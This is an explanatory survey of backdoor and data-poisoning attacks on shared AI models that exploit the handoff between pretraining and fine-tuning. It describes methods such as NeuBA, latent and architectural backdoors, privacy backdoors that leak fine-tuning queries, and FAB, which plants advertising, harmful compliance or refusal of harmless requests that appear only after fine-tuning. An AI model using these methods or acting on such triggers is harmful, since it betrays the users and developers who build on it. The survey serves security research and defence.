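# Attacks that use the split between pretraining and fine-tuning in shared AI models

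## What does one training stage hand to the next, and who can interfere?

Developers build almost every language model in use today through transfer learning, which means training a model on one body of data and then continuing on another, usually far smaller. A developer trains a general model on broad data (pretraining), and then the same developer or someone else trains it further for a task or a way of behaving (fine-tuning). The first stage gives the second a file of numbers, the model's weights. Nobody can tell from the file how those numbers got their values.

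Someone who can tamper with a single training stage may be able to plant a behaviour that other people, who have done nothing wrong, then carry into the finished model. How serious this is depends on what later training does to the planted behaviour and who has access to each stage.

### Two losses and one set of weights

Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models*, write the procedure as two minimisations. Pretraining looks for the weights θ that make a loss as small as possible:

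$$\theta_{\mathrm{PT}} = \arg\min_{\theta} L_{\mathrm{PT}}(\theta)$$

A loss is a number that measures how badly the model does on its training data. For a language model it is normally the error in predicting the next token, meaning a word or a piece of one. Fine-tuning starts from θ_PT and minimises a different loss on the new data:

$$(\theta_{\mathrm{FT}}, \varphi_{\mathrm{FT}}) = \arg\min_{\theta,\varphi} L_{\mathrm{FT}}(\theta, \varphi), \qquad \text{with } \theta \text{ starting at } \theta_{\mathrm{PT}}$$

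Here φ stands for the weights of a new output layer, which start at random values. A classifier needs this layer, for instance to sort film reviews into positive and negative. A chat model already produces text, so it doesn't need φ.

In practice, the pretrained weights strongly affect where fine-tuning ends up, even though a minimum of the fine-tuning loss is defined without reference to them. Training takes a limited number of small steps, and many settings of a large network's weights fit the fine-tuning data about equally well, so the search tends to stop at one close to where it started. Zhang and colleagues base their attack on the idea that a behaviour planted before fine-tuning may survive it if the weights change only slightly. Only experiments can settle whether the behaviour does survive (its persistence).

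Full fine-tuning updates every weight in the model. Freezing some layers, which means holding their weights fixed while the others train, takes less compute. At the extreme, the user freezes the entire pretrained model and trains only an output layer on the features it produces. Adapters also leave the original weights unchanged, but add a small trainable part. The best-known kind for language models is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which adds the product BA of two thin matrices to a frozen weight matrix W and trains only B and A. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, LoRA at a rank of 16 trains about 131,000 numbers and leaves 16.8 million frozen.

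The choice matters for security because frozen weights enter the finished model unchanged, along with anything an earlier party put in them, although the trained part may still change what the model does with them. Adapters are also small files that people share separately from the model. In *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) therefore treat releasing a malicious adapter as a separate route of attack, which requires no control over anyone's training run.

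People accept weights from strangers because training from scratch takes far more computing and data. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes training a model with 32 billion parameters on 1,024 H100 processors. The base model, which later contributors start from, took about 47 days, and everything after it took about 9. The paper estimates the total cost at $2.75 million, assuming $2 per processor-hour. A user who downloads the base model skips the 47 days and also needs far less data. For example, one of Zhang and colleagues' fine-tuning tasks, spotting toxic posts, had 12,380 training examples.

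### From web text to somebody else's fine-tune

Olmo 3 is a convenient model to follow because its maker, the non-profit Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), published the training data and intermediate checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) along with the final model, which few developers do. Olmo 3 Think 32B, the version that reasons step by step before answering, went through six stages, each starting from the weights the previous one produced. The figures come from Ettinger and colleagues.

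| Stage | Training material | Who supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 5.5 trillion tokens, about three quarters of them from web pages, the rest mainly academic PDFs and code | Anyone who publishes on the web, GitHub, arXiv or Wikipedia |
| Mid-training | 100 billion tokens in each of two runs, whose weights Ai2 then merged | Web sources again, after stricter selection; other AI models, including GPT-4.1, o4-mini and Qwen3 |
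| Long-context extension | 100 billion tokens, long documents mixed with mid-training data | Authors of academic PDFs, plus the mid-training suppliers |
| Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | 2.25 million prompts with answers | Chatbot users and public datasets for prompts; largely QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1 for answers |
| Preference training | 200,000 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer | Qwen3 32B for the better answer, the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B for the worse |
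| Reinforcement learning | About 105,000 prompts | Public problem sets; checking programs and a Qwen3 32B judge for the scores |

Anyone who can publish on the web can try to tamper with the data in the first row. Ai2 began with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and cut them to 9.7 billion by removing spam, duplicates, and pages of the wrong length or language. A well-written page planted by an attacker could pass these filters.

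After pretraining, much of the training data comes from other models. More than half of the mid-training mix is synthetic, and models from Alibaba's Qwen family supply text or scores for mid-training, SFT, preference training and reinforcement learning. *Open and Shut*, a newsletter essay on what "open" ought to mean, points out that Ai2 discloses its training data but the makers of Qwen and GPT-4 do not disclose theirs. So even with Ai2's disclosure, outsiders can trace where the data came from and who handled it only one step back.

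The loss changes along the way. Mid-training and long-context extension keep the next-token objective. SFT applies it to answers: for a prompt x and a model answer y, it minimises −log π(y | x), where π(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to y. Preference training teaches the model to favour the better of two answers. Olmo 3 does this with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which works on the pairs themselves. The older route, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), first trains a separate reward model to predict which answer people prefer, and then trains the language model to score well with it, often using an algorithm named PPO. Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, give the PPO objective as

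$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{SFT}}\big)$$

where r is the reward and the KL term is a penalty that grows as the new model's answers drift away from those of the SFT model. The constant β sets how heavily the penalty counts.

The next stage therefore uses the SFT model both as its starting weights and as the reference for how far training may go. DPO uses it as a reference in a similar way. Anyone who tampered with SFT has tampered with both the starting weights and the reference. Ettinger and colleagues, however, drop the penalty from their reinforcement learning, where most of the reward comes from checks that a program can run, such as whether code passes its tests.

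The order of the stages can also vary. The K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a newer family of open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. The largest was trained on 15.1 trillion tokens in pretraining and about 1.9 trillion in mid-training. The team then used reinforcement learning to train five specialists from that checkpoint, merged their weights into a single model, and finally ran SFT to close the remaining gaps. A safety check that assumes reinforcement learning comes last would run too early, before SFT. About 10 trillion of the pretraining tokens are synthetic, so web authors are no longer the only outside influence even on the first stage.

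The developer then releases the model for others to train further. Ai2 described Olmo 3's base version as "ideal for continued pre-training or fine-tuning", according to VentureBeat's *Ai2's Olmo 3 family challenges Qwen and Llama with efficient open reasoning*. The downstream user supplies the data for this last step but trusts the developer and the hosting site for the weights. Zhang and colleagues point out that a malicious download source, or an attack on the download itself, could compromise the weights just as a malicious developer could.

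Developers of base models also build on other developers' models. On 1 December 2026 Ai2 released a research agent with 4 billion parameters, which it presents in *Introducing DR Tulu 2*. HeadTopics reports that Ai2 made the agent by applying reinforcement learning to Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B.

### Describing an attacker

A single-stage attacker can influence only one of these stages. A useful description of such an attacker states four things: which stage they can reach, what kind of access they have there, what they know about the stages that follow, and what they want to achieve. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the attack taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses much the same dimensions. The OECD's summary of it lists the attacker's goals, capabilities and access, and knowledge of the learning process.

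Li and colleagues found that research on fine-tuning most often assumes the attacker has access to data. The attacker adds or alters training examples, known as data poisoning, usually within a set limit. In Sanderson and colleagues' set-up, for example, the attacker at each stage may replace only a fixed share of the examples. Access to the weights gives an attacker much more power, because they can edit the weights directly or train them on any objective. When many parties train one model jointly, a participant may instead submit weight updates or hold only part of the model.

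An attacker's knowledge needs to be described separately from their access, because the usual terms, "white-box" and "black-box", mix the two. The same attacker could be black-box in one paper and white-box in another. Zhang and colleagues call their own attack black-box because the attacker knows nothing about the downstream task, even though this attacker trains the base model and releases its weights. Li and colleagues use white-box for anyone who can read and change the weights, and black-box for a customer who can only upload data to a fine-tuning service and look at the outputs.

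Attackers often want to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only under a condition they chose. This condition, called the trigger, is typically some feature of the input. An attacker may also want a change with no trigger, such as a general weakening of the model's refusals, or may want to extract private information about the data a later party uses for fine-tuning.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) specify all four parts with unusual care in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. Their attacker can reach only pretraining, and only through text documents that make up at most 0.1% of the corpus and land at random positions in it. The attacker doesn't know the model's architecture, the rest of the data, or the format the developer will later use for conversations. The attacker wants the finished model, working as an agent that issues commands on a user's computer, to run a harmful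 command when the trigger is present and behave normally otherwise. The result may change if any of these parts changes, so a finding about this attacker does not carry over to one who publishes a doctored base model.

"Staged training attack" would fairly describe everything in this family, but it is not a settled term. Researchers write about backdoors, poisoning and supply-chain attacks, which overlap. A backdoor is an outcome, poisoning is a means, and "supply chain" refers to the route the damage took, so a base model that carries a backdoor because someone poisoned its training text can fall under all three. Li and colleagues note that even "fine-tuning attack" has no consistent definition. Some researchers use it to mean planting triggers, while others mean the loss of safe behaviour after further training.

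### Attack success rate and clean accuracy

The standard score for a backdoor is the attack success rate (ASR):

$$\mathrm{ASR} = \frac{\text{triggered test cases that show the planted behaviour}}{\text{all triggered test cases}}$$

When measuring attack success rate (ASR) for classifiers, Zhang and colleagues leave out inputs that already belong to the attacker's target category, since a correct answer there would look like a success. For text generators, Sanderson and colleagues define ASR as the probability that the final model's answer to a prompt with the trigger added falls within a set of unwanted behaviours.

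A high ASR means little by itself, because a model that misbehaved on every input would score 100%, but its first user would notice and discard it. Papers therefore also report clean accuracy, which measures how well the model does its ordinary work on inputs without the trigger. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, poisoned models with 4 billion parameters averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after pretraining, compared with 58.3% for an unpoisoned one. A buyer who ran only those benchmarks would have no reason to suspect poisoning.

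These numbers need two controls. The first is how often the planted behaviour appears without the trigger, which Sanderson and colleagues call clean ASR. The second is how often an unpoisoned model shows the behaviour with the trigger, since without that figure an ordinary fault could be mistaken for a backdoor. When Hu and colleagues ran both controls, their poisoned models produced the harmful command in at most 0.06% of samples without the trigger, and their unpoisoned models never produced it.

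However, ASR figures from different papers are hard to compare. Hu and colleagues mostly count a prompt as a success if at least one of 32 attempts produces the command, reasoning that a deployed agent will meet the trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once. This measure is sensible, but it gives much higher numbers than a single attempt would. If each attempt worked 5% of the time, independently of the others, at least one of 32 would work 81% of the time. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned each model five times from different random starts and report the best ASR for each category, which is closer to what a lucky attacker could get than to what an attacker should expect.

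## Does a backdoor in a base model survive fine-tuning on clean data?

An attacker who publishes a base model controls its weights only until release. The person who downloads it chooses the task, the data, the learning rate (which sets the size of each training step) and the number of layers to train, and the attacker can only guess at these choices. In many published experiments, the planted behaviour survived fine-tuning almost intact, while in others it disappeared after a single pass through the user's data. The outcome seems to depend mostly on whether fine-tuning changes the part of the model that the trigger relies on.

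### A backdoor in a model with two weights

Training corrects errors. A backdoor that never fires on clean data causes no errors there, so clean training has nothing to correct. A model small enough to work through by hand shows how far this goes. It takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂, and computes

$$f(x) = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$$

The correct answer y depends only on x₁. The other input, x₂, is the trigger, which the attacker sets to 1 when they want the model to misbehave. They released the model with w₂ = 10, so the trigger adds 10 to the output. The user now fine-tunes on clean examples with the squared loss ½(f(x) − y)². Each training step at learning rate η changes the trigger's weight by

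$$\Delta w_2 = -\eta\,\big(f(x) - y\big)\,x_2$$

If x₂ is zero in every clean example, this change is zero, so w₂ stays at 10 even if the user trains for a million steps and reduces the error on clean data to zero.

Clean data are rarely so tidy. Suppose instead that x₂ is faint random noise, independent of x₁, with mean zero and variance 0.01. The error f(x) − y then has a part that depends on x₁ and a part equal to w₂x₂. After multiplication by x₂, the x₁ part averages out to zero and the other part averages 0.01 × w₂. On average, then, each step does this:

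$$w_2 \;\leftarrow\; (1 - 0.01\,\eta)\, w_2$$

At a learning rate of 0.1, the weight is multiplied by 0.999 at each step. After 1,000 steps about 37% of it remains, and the trigger adds 3.7 to the output instead of 10. If adding 2 is enough to change the model's decision, the ASR is still 100% at that point, even though nearly two thirds of the backdoor is gone. The ASR collapses at around step 1,600, when the trigger's contribution drops below 2. A high ASR after a short fine-tune is therefore weak evidence that the attack would survive a long one.

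By the same arithmetic, the weight decays faster with a higher learning rate or a trigger feature that is more common in clean data. With a learning rate of 0.5, less than 1% of the weight is left after 1,000 steps. If the trigger feature is common enough to have a variance of 1 instead of 0.01, the weight falls below 1% in 44 steps at the original learning rate.

Real networks do not keep a separate weight for each feature. Ordinary inputs and triggered ones pass through the same layers, so clean training can move weights that the trigger needs even if the trigger itself never turns up. Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, give the general rule. Let L_P be the loss on triggered inputs, which is low when the backdoor works. One step of clean fine-tuning changes it by approximately

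$$L_P(\theta - \eta \nabla L_{\mathrm{FT}}) - L_P(\theta) \;\approx\; -\eta\; \nabla L_P(\theta) \cdot \nabla L_{\mathrm{FT}}(\theta)$$

where ∇ marks a gradient, the direction in which a loss rises fastest. If the two gradients are at right angles, their product is zero and the user's step leaves the backdoor alone. If they point in opposing directions, L_P rises and the backdoor weakens. In a space with millions of dimensions, two unrelated directions are usually close to right angles. That is a reason to expect backdoors to last, though not a proof, since these gradients come from the same network and are hardly unrelated.

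### What attackers tied the trigger to, 2019 to 2024

Most of the evidence on this attacker dates from 2019 to 2021 and comes from image classifiers and text models such as BERT, which Google released in 2018 and is tiny by current standards. Users fine-tuned these models for one classification task at a time. The attacker's central difficulty is still the same. They would most like to tie the trigger to a label in the finished model, but that label does not exist when they release the weights.

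Kurita and colleagues still tied the trigger to a label, by guessing the task. Their attacker wants a sentiment classifier to rate any text containing a chosen word as positive, or a spam filter to let it through. The attacker trains BERT on poisoned examples of that task, with a penalty whenever the two gradients in the formula above oppose each other. The penalty steers training towards weights that the user's fine-tuning is unlikely to undo. To compute it, the attacker needs the user's data or a stand-in. With film reviews from another dataset as the stand-in, the ASR after clean fine-tuning was 99.8%, against 14.5% without the penalty. An unpoisoned model made the same error on 4.2% of the test sentences. With two other stand-ins, poisoning without the penalty also reached 100%, so the penalty does not always matter. Company names worked as triggers too. With the names of five technology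 companies as triggers and the user's full dataset available to the attacker, the ASR was again 100%, so a firm could in principle get every sentence that mentions it rated as positive.

A year earlier, Yao, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Regula Sub-rosa*, had tied the trigger to features inside the network. An image model processes a picture layer by layer, and each layer turns it into a list of numbers that describe its features. In their "latent backdoor", the attacker trains the early layers until any picture with the trigger produces nearly the same numbers as a photo of one particular person. The attacker then deletes that person from the model's list of possible answers, so testing the released model's answers can't reveal the backdoor. If a company later builds a face recognition system on this model and enrols that person, the new layers learn to match those numbers to them. The system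 then also identifies anyone who shows the trigger as that person. This is an early case of behaviour that appears only after fine-tuning.

The latent backdoor works only if the target is among the user's classes and the user freezes the layers that hold the trigger. In 2019 freezing was fairly likely, since tutorials from Google and Facebook advised users to train only the last layer. With at most 50 images of the target, Yao and colleagues measured an attack success rate (ASR) of 96.6% on handwritten digits and 100% on traffic signs, faces and irises. The attacker can also put triggers for several targets in one model, in case only some of them become classes. With triggers for nine politicians who might become president, the ASR was still 60%. On faces, though, the backdoor lowered the finished model's accuracy on clean photos to 91.8%, compared with 97.4% for one built on a clean base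 model, and a user who had both would notice the difference.

Zhang and colleagues' attack, NeuBA (neuron-level backdoor attack), needs neither guess. It adds a second pretraining task that trains the model to output one fixed vector whenever the trigger is present, whatever the rest of the input contains. The user's output layer then receives the same vector every time, so it gives the same label. The attacker can't choose that label because it depends on the output layer's random starting values, so they have to plant several triggers with very different vectors and find out later which label each one produces. By the paper's best-of-five measure, the ASR was between 92% and 100% on three text tasks and 100% on three image tasks.

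In *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All*, also from 2021, Shen, Ji and colleagues arrived at much the same design. They also published a backdoored model on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and the company confirmed the threat.

The attack in *BadPre* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2021) makes a model fail on triggered inputs without choosing what the wrong output will be. BERT learns by filling in missing words, and the attacker trains it to fill in random wrong ones whenever the trigger is present. The damage carries over to whatever task the user trains it on next. On triggered inputs, several of the fine-tuned models did no better than guessing, scoring 51% on a two-answer sentiment task and 33% on a three-answer reasoning task. Question answering held up better, with scores falling from about 75 to between 56 and 61. A variant that trained BERT to fill in antonyms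 did not carry over to later tasks. Chen and colleagues suspect this is because a word and its opposite fit the same contexts. If so, the antonyms presumably did little to change how BERT represents a sentence, which later tasks rely on.

The latest and most durable of these attacks is TransTroj, which targets image models. *Model Supply Chain Poisoning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) returns to tying the trigger to the representation of a class, which the attacker estimates from ten pictures found online, but chooses the trigger in a new way. The attacker first searches for a faint pattern that a clean model already represents somewhat like the target class, then trains the model to close the gap between the two representations. When the user fine-tunes on real pictures of that class, the training keeps in use the features that the trigger relies on. In terms of the two-weight model, the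 attacker has moved the trigger onto a feature that the clean task needs. After 20 epochs (passes through the data) of fine-tuning with every layer free to change, the ASR was between 91% and 100% on six tasks. The paper calls the attack "task-agnostic", which overstates its scope because the target class still has to occur in the user's task.

In these designs, an attacker who wants the fine-tuned model to give a particular wrong answer has to guess the user's task. Keeping the task secret makes this harder, but it offers limited protection because an attacker who only wants some wrong answer does not need to know the task.

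### What wears a backdoor down

Each attack also has conditions under which it weakens or fails.

| Attack | ASR in good conditions | ASR in bad conditions | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight poisoning (Kurita and colleagues), sentiment | 100% | 50% | The user trained at a higher learning rate with smaller batches |
| Latent backdoor (Yao and colleagues), faces | 100% | 0% | The user also trained layers earlier than the one holding the trigger |
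| NeuBA (Zhang and colleagues), spam | 92–99% | Under 20% | The trigger words occurred in the user's data |
| NeuBA, retested by Wang and colleagues, 256 kinds of object | 97% | 46% | The user trained for ten more epochs |
| TransTroj (Wang and colleagues), pets | 99.7% | 33% | The user reset the last four convolutional layers before training |

The learning-rate result agrees with the two-weight model. Kurita and colleagues checked whether the attacker had just prepared for the wrong rate, and found that poisoning at the higher rate did not help. Larger steps during the user's fine-tuning do more damage to the backdoor. They also reduce accuracy, which fell by two points for an unpoisoned model in the same conditions. Zhang and colleagues saw the same decline with rising learning rates on all three of their text tasks.

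The spam result for NeuBA corresponds to the case where x₂ is common in clean data. Nearly all these attackers choose rare triggers because a rare trigger is less likely to go off by accident, and the user's data is less likely to contain anything that would overwrite it.

The latent backdoor's success rate dropped the most sharply of all, to zero. A user could disable the backdoor without suspecting it was there, just by training more layers than the instructions recommend. Yao and colleagues put the trigger in the 14th of 16 layers. The attack worked every time if the user left the first 14 layers unchanged, but never worked if training changed any of them. However, their users had small datasets, and accuracy on clean inputs dropped as they trained more layers. A user with plenty of data would lose less accuracy.

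Wang and colleagues' retest of NeuBA calls for some caution, because they were promoting a rival attack and had to extend NeuBA themselves from two-class to multi-class tasks. Still, one of their results fits an earlier finding by Zhang and colleagues, whose triggers all tended to produce the same predicted class in networks with batch normalisation, a method of rescaling a network's internal signals. On ResNet-18, an image network that uses this method, NeuBA's ASR stayed below 14% on all six tasks.

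Whether a backdoor survives also depends on the task. On spam detection, Kurita and colleagues reached an attack success rate of only 58% without harming the filter's ordinary performance. They think spam contains so many obvious signals, such as get-rich-quick offers, that the trigger can't easily outweigh them.

Some users prune a model before fine-tuning it, removing neurons that rarely activate on clean inputs. Against NeuBA on the sentiment task, pruning cut the ASR to 9% for one label and 13% for the other, and lowered clean accuracy by only about one point. It did little against TransTroj, where the ASR was still 90% with half of the network's channels masked, while accuracy had dropped from 88% to 77%. This is what one would expect if the trigger shares its features with the clean task, because the neurons it needs would also be active on clean inputs.

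These experiments use different models, tasks and definitions of success, so it is useful to compare backdoors within one experiment. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) compares three kinds in a model trained on German traffic signs and then fine-tuned on a much smaller set of 3,158 Belgian ones. A backdoor from poisoned training data faded slowly over many epochs. One made by editing the weights directly was gone after a single epoch. The third kind remained because it was built into the architecture, the code that defines how the layers connect. The attacker had added a path with no trainable parameters from the input image to a late layer.

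An architectural backdoor can survive even if the user discards all the weights. Bober-Irizar and colleagues retrained a backdoored model from scratch to recognise twelve celebrities. Accuracy still fell to chance when the trigger was present, and one model identified every face as Will Smith. But the attacker could not choose which wrong answer the model gave, and anyone who inspects the code can see the extra connection. A user who loads downloaded weights into their own trusted copy of a standard architecture avoids the attack.

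The trainable parts of the network can also learn to cancel an architectural backdoor if training data accidentally triggers it. When Bober-Irizar and colleagues used a program to search for backdoored architectures, fine-tuning neutralised almost all the ones it found within a few epochs. The only exceptions responded to pixel values that no real image contains, so clean data never triggers them, just as x₂ is always 0 on clean data in the two-weight model.

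None of these experiments involved a model that writes text, and Zhang and colleagues named chatbots as a gap. The clearest evidence that planted behaviour can persist in larger language models comes from attacks with a different aim, stealing the user's data.

### Base models that leak the fine-tuning data

A company may fine-tune a downloaded model on private data, such as customer messages or medical notes. An attacker can prepare the base model's weights to store those examples in a form the attacker can later recover. This attack relies on the user's fine-tuning to write the data into the weights, rather than having to survive it.

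Feng and Tramèr (2024), in *Privacy Backdoors*, show this most directly. Take one unit of a network that computes w·x + b and passes the result on if it is positive, or passes on zero otherwise. If the unit is active on a training example x, a step of gradient descent changes its weights and its bias b by

$$\Delta w = -\eta\, g\, x, \qquad \Delta b = -\eta\, g$$

where g measures how strongly the loss depends on the unit's output. Dividing the first by the second gives x, the training example itself. The attacker knows the original values because they released them, and can read the new ones from the finished model if the user publishes it.

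The division only works if the unit was active on a single example during the whole run, because later examples would mix with the first. Feng and Tramèr therefore designed units, called data traps, in which the update that stores an example also switches the unit off for the rest of training. The unit switches off only if the model misclassifies the captured example at that moment, which happens with probability 1 − 1/C when there are C classes. In a small image classifier with 10 classes and 64 traps, the attacker could expect to recover about 58 examples at best. Most of the images Feng and Tramèr recovered from this classifier were almost indistinguishable from the originals.

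Larger models are harder to backdoor, because the prepared weights drift during training and a trap that fails to close can disturb the rest of the network. Feng and Tramèr still recovered dozens of fine-tuning examples from BERT and from ViT, an image model with a similar design. In their experiments, the user trains every weight for a classification task with plain gradient descent. They left LoRA to later work. Developers usually train language models with optimisers such as Adam, which rescale the step for each weight separately, so the division above would not work without changes.

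An attacker who can only query the finished model learns less, but still a lot. Feng and Tramèr recovered whole training inputs this way from simple models. They could also tell with 100% accuracy whether a given record was in the training data, a task called membership inference. Against a model that hasn't been tampered with, this usually takes statistical guesswork. A trap that only one record can set off removes the guesswork, because its state after training shows whether that record was there. In concurrent papers, Wen and colleagues and Liu and colleagues also rigged base models to leak. Their attacks needed only query access but had more modest goals.

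The standard protection against this sort of membership leak is differential privacy, which adds noise during training so that including or leaving out one record can change the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, apart from a small allowance. Developers often accept a large ε because they assume real attackers will extract far less than the limit allows. Feng and Tramèr cite a system with ε above 9, which permits a factor of more than 8,000. With their backdoored model, the measured leakage came close to the theoretical maximum. A large ε therefore gives little protection when the base model is untrusted, though it may be tolerable with a trusted one.

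The attack that matters most for chat models needs no specially built units. In *Be Careful When Fine-Tuning on Open-Source LLMs*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) extracted the queries, or prompts, on which a user had fine-tuned a language model. Queries are often the valuable part of a dataset because they record what customers ask or what a firm's experts thought worth teaching, and anyone who has them can get answers from another strong model.

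The weak point is a default setting. Supervised fine-tuning needs only the loss on the answer, but several popular training frameworks, including Hugging Face's TRL, count the query as well, so that the model minimises

$$-\log \pi(x) \;-\; \log \pi(y \mid x)$$

The extra first term trains the model to produce the user's queries, which an assistant never has to do, and encourages it to memorise them.

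Before releasing the base model, the attacker trains it on their own dataset to respond to a secret instruction by repeating, word for word, a training query that starts with a given word, and to decline if it has seen no such query. This behavior survives when a user fine-tunes the model on private data, so the model can now repeat queries from that data. Once the user puts the model online, the attacker sends the instruction many times and collects the responses. Suitable targets are easy to find because developers often say which base model they used.

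Zhang, Sun and colleagues tested four models from the Qwen and Llama families, with 3 to 32 billion parameters. The attacker and the user each had 5,000 examples. Over 99% of the user's queries did not occur in the attacker's data, so the model could not have learned those queries before release. In the setting the researchers consider realistic, the attacker recovered up to 76.3% of the 5,000 queries perfectly. When the attacker already knew the queries' opening words, the figure rose to 94.9%.

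Those are the best cases. The table covers a broader range of results and shows how closely the model's output matches a real query. Each figure is the percentage score for the best match among ten attempts. "Honest" means a model that received the same instruction but not the attacker's extra training.

| Base model | General data, honest | General data, backdoored | Finance data, honest | Finance data, backdoored |
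|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3B | 23.5 | 49.4 | 19.4 | 38.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 27.4 | 63.5 | 31.6 | 71.6 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 29.8 | 81.5 | 28.5 | 67.3 |
| Qwen2.5, 32B | 33.0 | 81.3 | 38.2 | 76.5 |

The backdoor roughly doubles the score or raises it further, and the smallest model leaks the least. Models without the backdoor also score above zero, so some of the exposure comes from fine-tuning itself. A user would have little reason to be suspicious, because the backdoored models score within one point of the models without the backdoor on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and all four do somewhat better on AlpacaEval 2, a test of how well a model follows instructions.

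The researchers also tried to defend against the attack by looking for models that were unusually good at repeating training queries when given a plain instruction to do so, training for more epochs to try to remove the backdoor, and adding differential privacy. Nothing stopped the attack without making the model substantially less useful. It is unsurprising that extra epochs failed, since the model can memorise more of the queries with each one. If Zhang, Sun and colleagues are right about the cause, computing the loss on the answers alone is more promising, and users can set this in their own training code whether or not they trust the base model.

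## Can clean fine-tuning itself switch planted behaviour on?

The backdoors described so far already work when the attacker releases the model, and the attacker hopes they will still work after the user fine-tunes it. Anyone who tried the trigger on the released model would see the planted behaviour. In a newer group of attacks, the released model behaves normally even when the trigger is present, and the planted behaviour appears only after a user fine-tunes the model on clean data.

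An attack that plants dormant behaviour succeeds if the attack success rate (ASR) is near zero before fine-tuning and high afterwards. A backdoor that survives fine-tuning starts with a high ASR and keeps most of it. If the ASR falls from 97% to 22%, part of the backdoor has survived, but fine-tuning has not activated anything.

Yao and colleagues' latent backdoor is an intermediate case. Testing the released model's answers could not reveal it, but Shin and Park (2024) point out in *Unlearn to Relearn Backdoors* that pictures with the trigger already produced clearly different features inside the network, so someone who examined those features might have noticed the backdoor.

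### A planted tendency and its suppressor

A toy illustration, with invented numbers, shows how harmless training could bring out harmful behaviour. Suppose a model misbehaves whenever a certain score is above zero. The attacker plants a tendency that adds 1.0 to the score, then masks it with a suppressor that subtracts 1.2. The released model has a score of −0.2 and behaves well. Ordinary fine-tuning then wears the suppressor down to −0.3 and leaves the tendency alone:

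$$1.0 - 1.2 = -0.2 \quad\longrightarrow\quad 1.0 - 0.3 = +0.7$$

The user's data contained no bad examples. Training on it merely weakened the suppressor.

The behaviour appears once the suppressor has lost more than a sixth of its strength, because the score then rises above zero. If fine-tuning shrank the suppressor and the tendency by the same fraction, the score would stay negative however long the user trained. The attacker therefore needs a suppressor that weakens faster than the tendency it masks. If the tendency also weakens, but more slowly, the behaviour will appear and later fade.

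Real networks don't contain two labelled numbers like these, but fine-tuning can have a similar effect on them. Fine-tuning a language model on harmless data often undoes part of its training to refuse harmful requests. Shin and Park noticed the same thing with backdoors in image classifiers. After they had trained a backdoor away, further clean training often brought some of it back. Their attack, DeferBad, builds on this observation and makes the backdoor more likely to return. Before release, the attacker trains the model to answer correctly despite the trigger, without fully removing what the trigger relies on.

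On CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes, Shin and Park measured an ASR of at most 0.6% in the concealed models. After fine-tuning on clean data, the ASR rose to between 48.5% and 94.1%, depending on the network and the kind of trigger. The attack was much less dependable on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. One combination of network and trigger reached 82%, but another stayed at 0.04%, so fine-tuning hadn't activated the planted behaviour.

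### Training a model for what it will become

Gloaguen, Vero and colleagues (2025), in *Watch Your Steps*, brought dormant behaviour to language models with an attack named FAB (finetuning-activated adversarial behaviors). FAB has no separate suppressor. Instead, the attacker specifies how the model should behave before and after fine-tuning, and searches for weights that meet both requirements. In simplified form, the objective is

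$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta,\, \pi_{\text{benign}}\big) \;+\; \lambda\, L_{\text{adv}}\big(\mathrm{ft}(\theta)\big)$$

The first term is the same kind of penalty as in the PPO objective, with a benign model as the reference. In the second term, ft(θ) is the weights after a short simulated fine-tune, and L_adv is low when the model with those weights shows the planted behaviour. The constant λ balances the two terms. Because the terms apply to different weights, θ and ft(θ), a single released model can satisfy both.

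At each step of the attack, the attacker fine-tunes a temporary copy of the model, measures how far the copy is from the planted behaviour, and adjusts the original weights to reduce that distance. An exact adjustment would require calculating how every original weight affects every fine-tuned one, which takes far too much computation. FAB instead assumes that changing the original weights changes the fine-tuned weights by the same amount. This approximation is crude but reasonable when fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly. Training a model for how it will respond to further training is called meta-learning, which researchers developed to make models that learn new tasks quickly.

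Fine-tuning runs on different data can move the weights in partly similar ways, so a simulation can prepare for the user's fine-tuning even though the attacker never sees the user's data. The simulation only has to resemble that movement, not predict what the user's model will learn. FAB also includes a third term, which trains the model to show the planted behaviour after random noise has shifted the weights. The noise stands in for changes that the simulation missed.

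Gloaguen and colleagues tested simulation and noise separately and together on a 1-billion-parameter model they had prepared to insert advertising. After the user fine-tuned the model on medical questions, the ASR was 11.9% with simulation alone, 0.2% with noise alone and 40.1% with both. Noise alone did not plant the behaviour, but it made the simulated activation carry over much better to data the attacker had not used.

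The attacker doesn't gain from guessing the user's dataset either. Simulating fine-tuning on Alpaca, a collection of general instructions and answers, worked best. The attack did worst when the attacker simulated fine-tuning on the same dataset that the user later trained on. This was true for medical questions, where the ASR was only 2.1%, and for code and maths. Keeping the fine-tuning data secret, which gave some protection against the attacks on classifiers, would not help against FAB.

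### What FAB achieved on small language models

Gloaguen and colleagues planted three behaviours: naming a fast-food brand in answers to unrelated questions, complying with harmful requests, and refusing harmless ones. They used Phi-2 (2.7 billion parameters) and two Llama 3.2 models (1 and 3 billion). The table gives the percentage of answers that showed the behaviour before fine-tuning and after 2,000 steps on each of four clean datasets. The figure after the slash is for a clean model that received the same fine-tuning.

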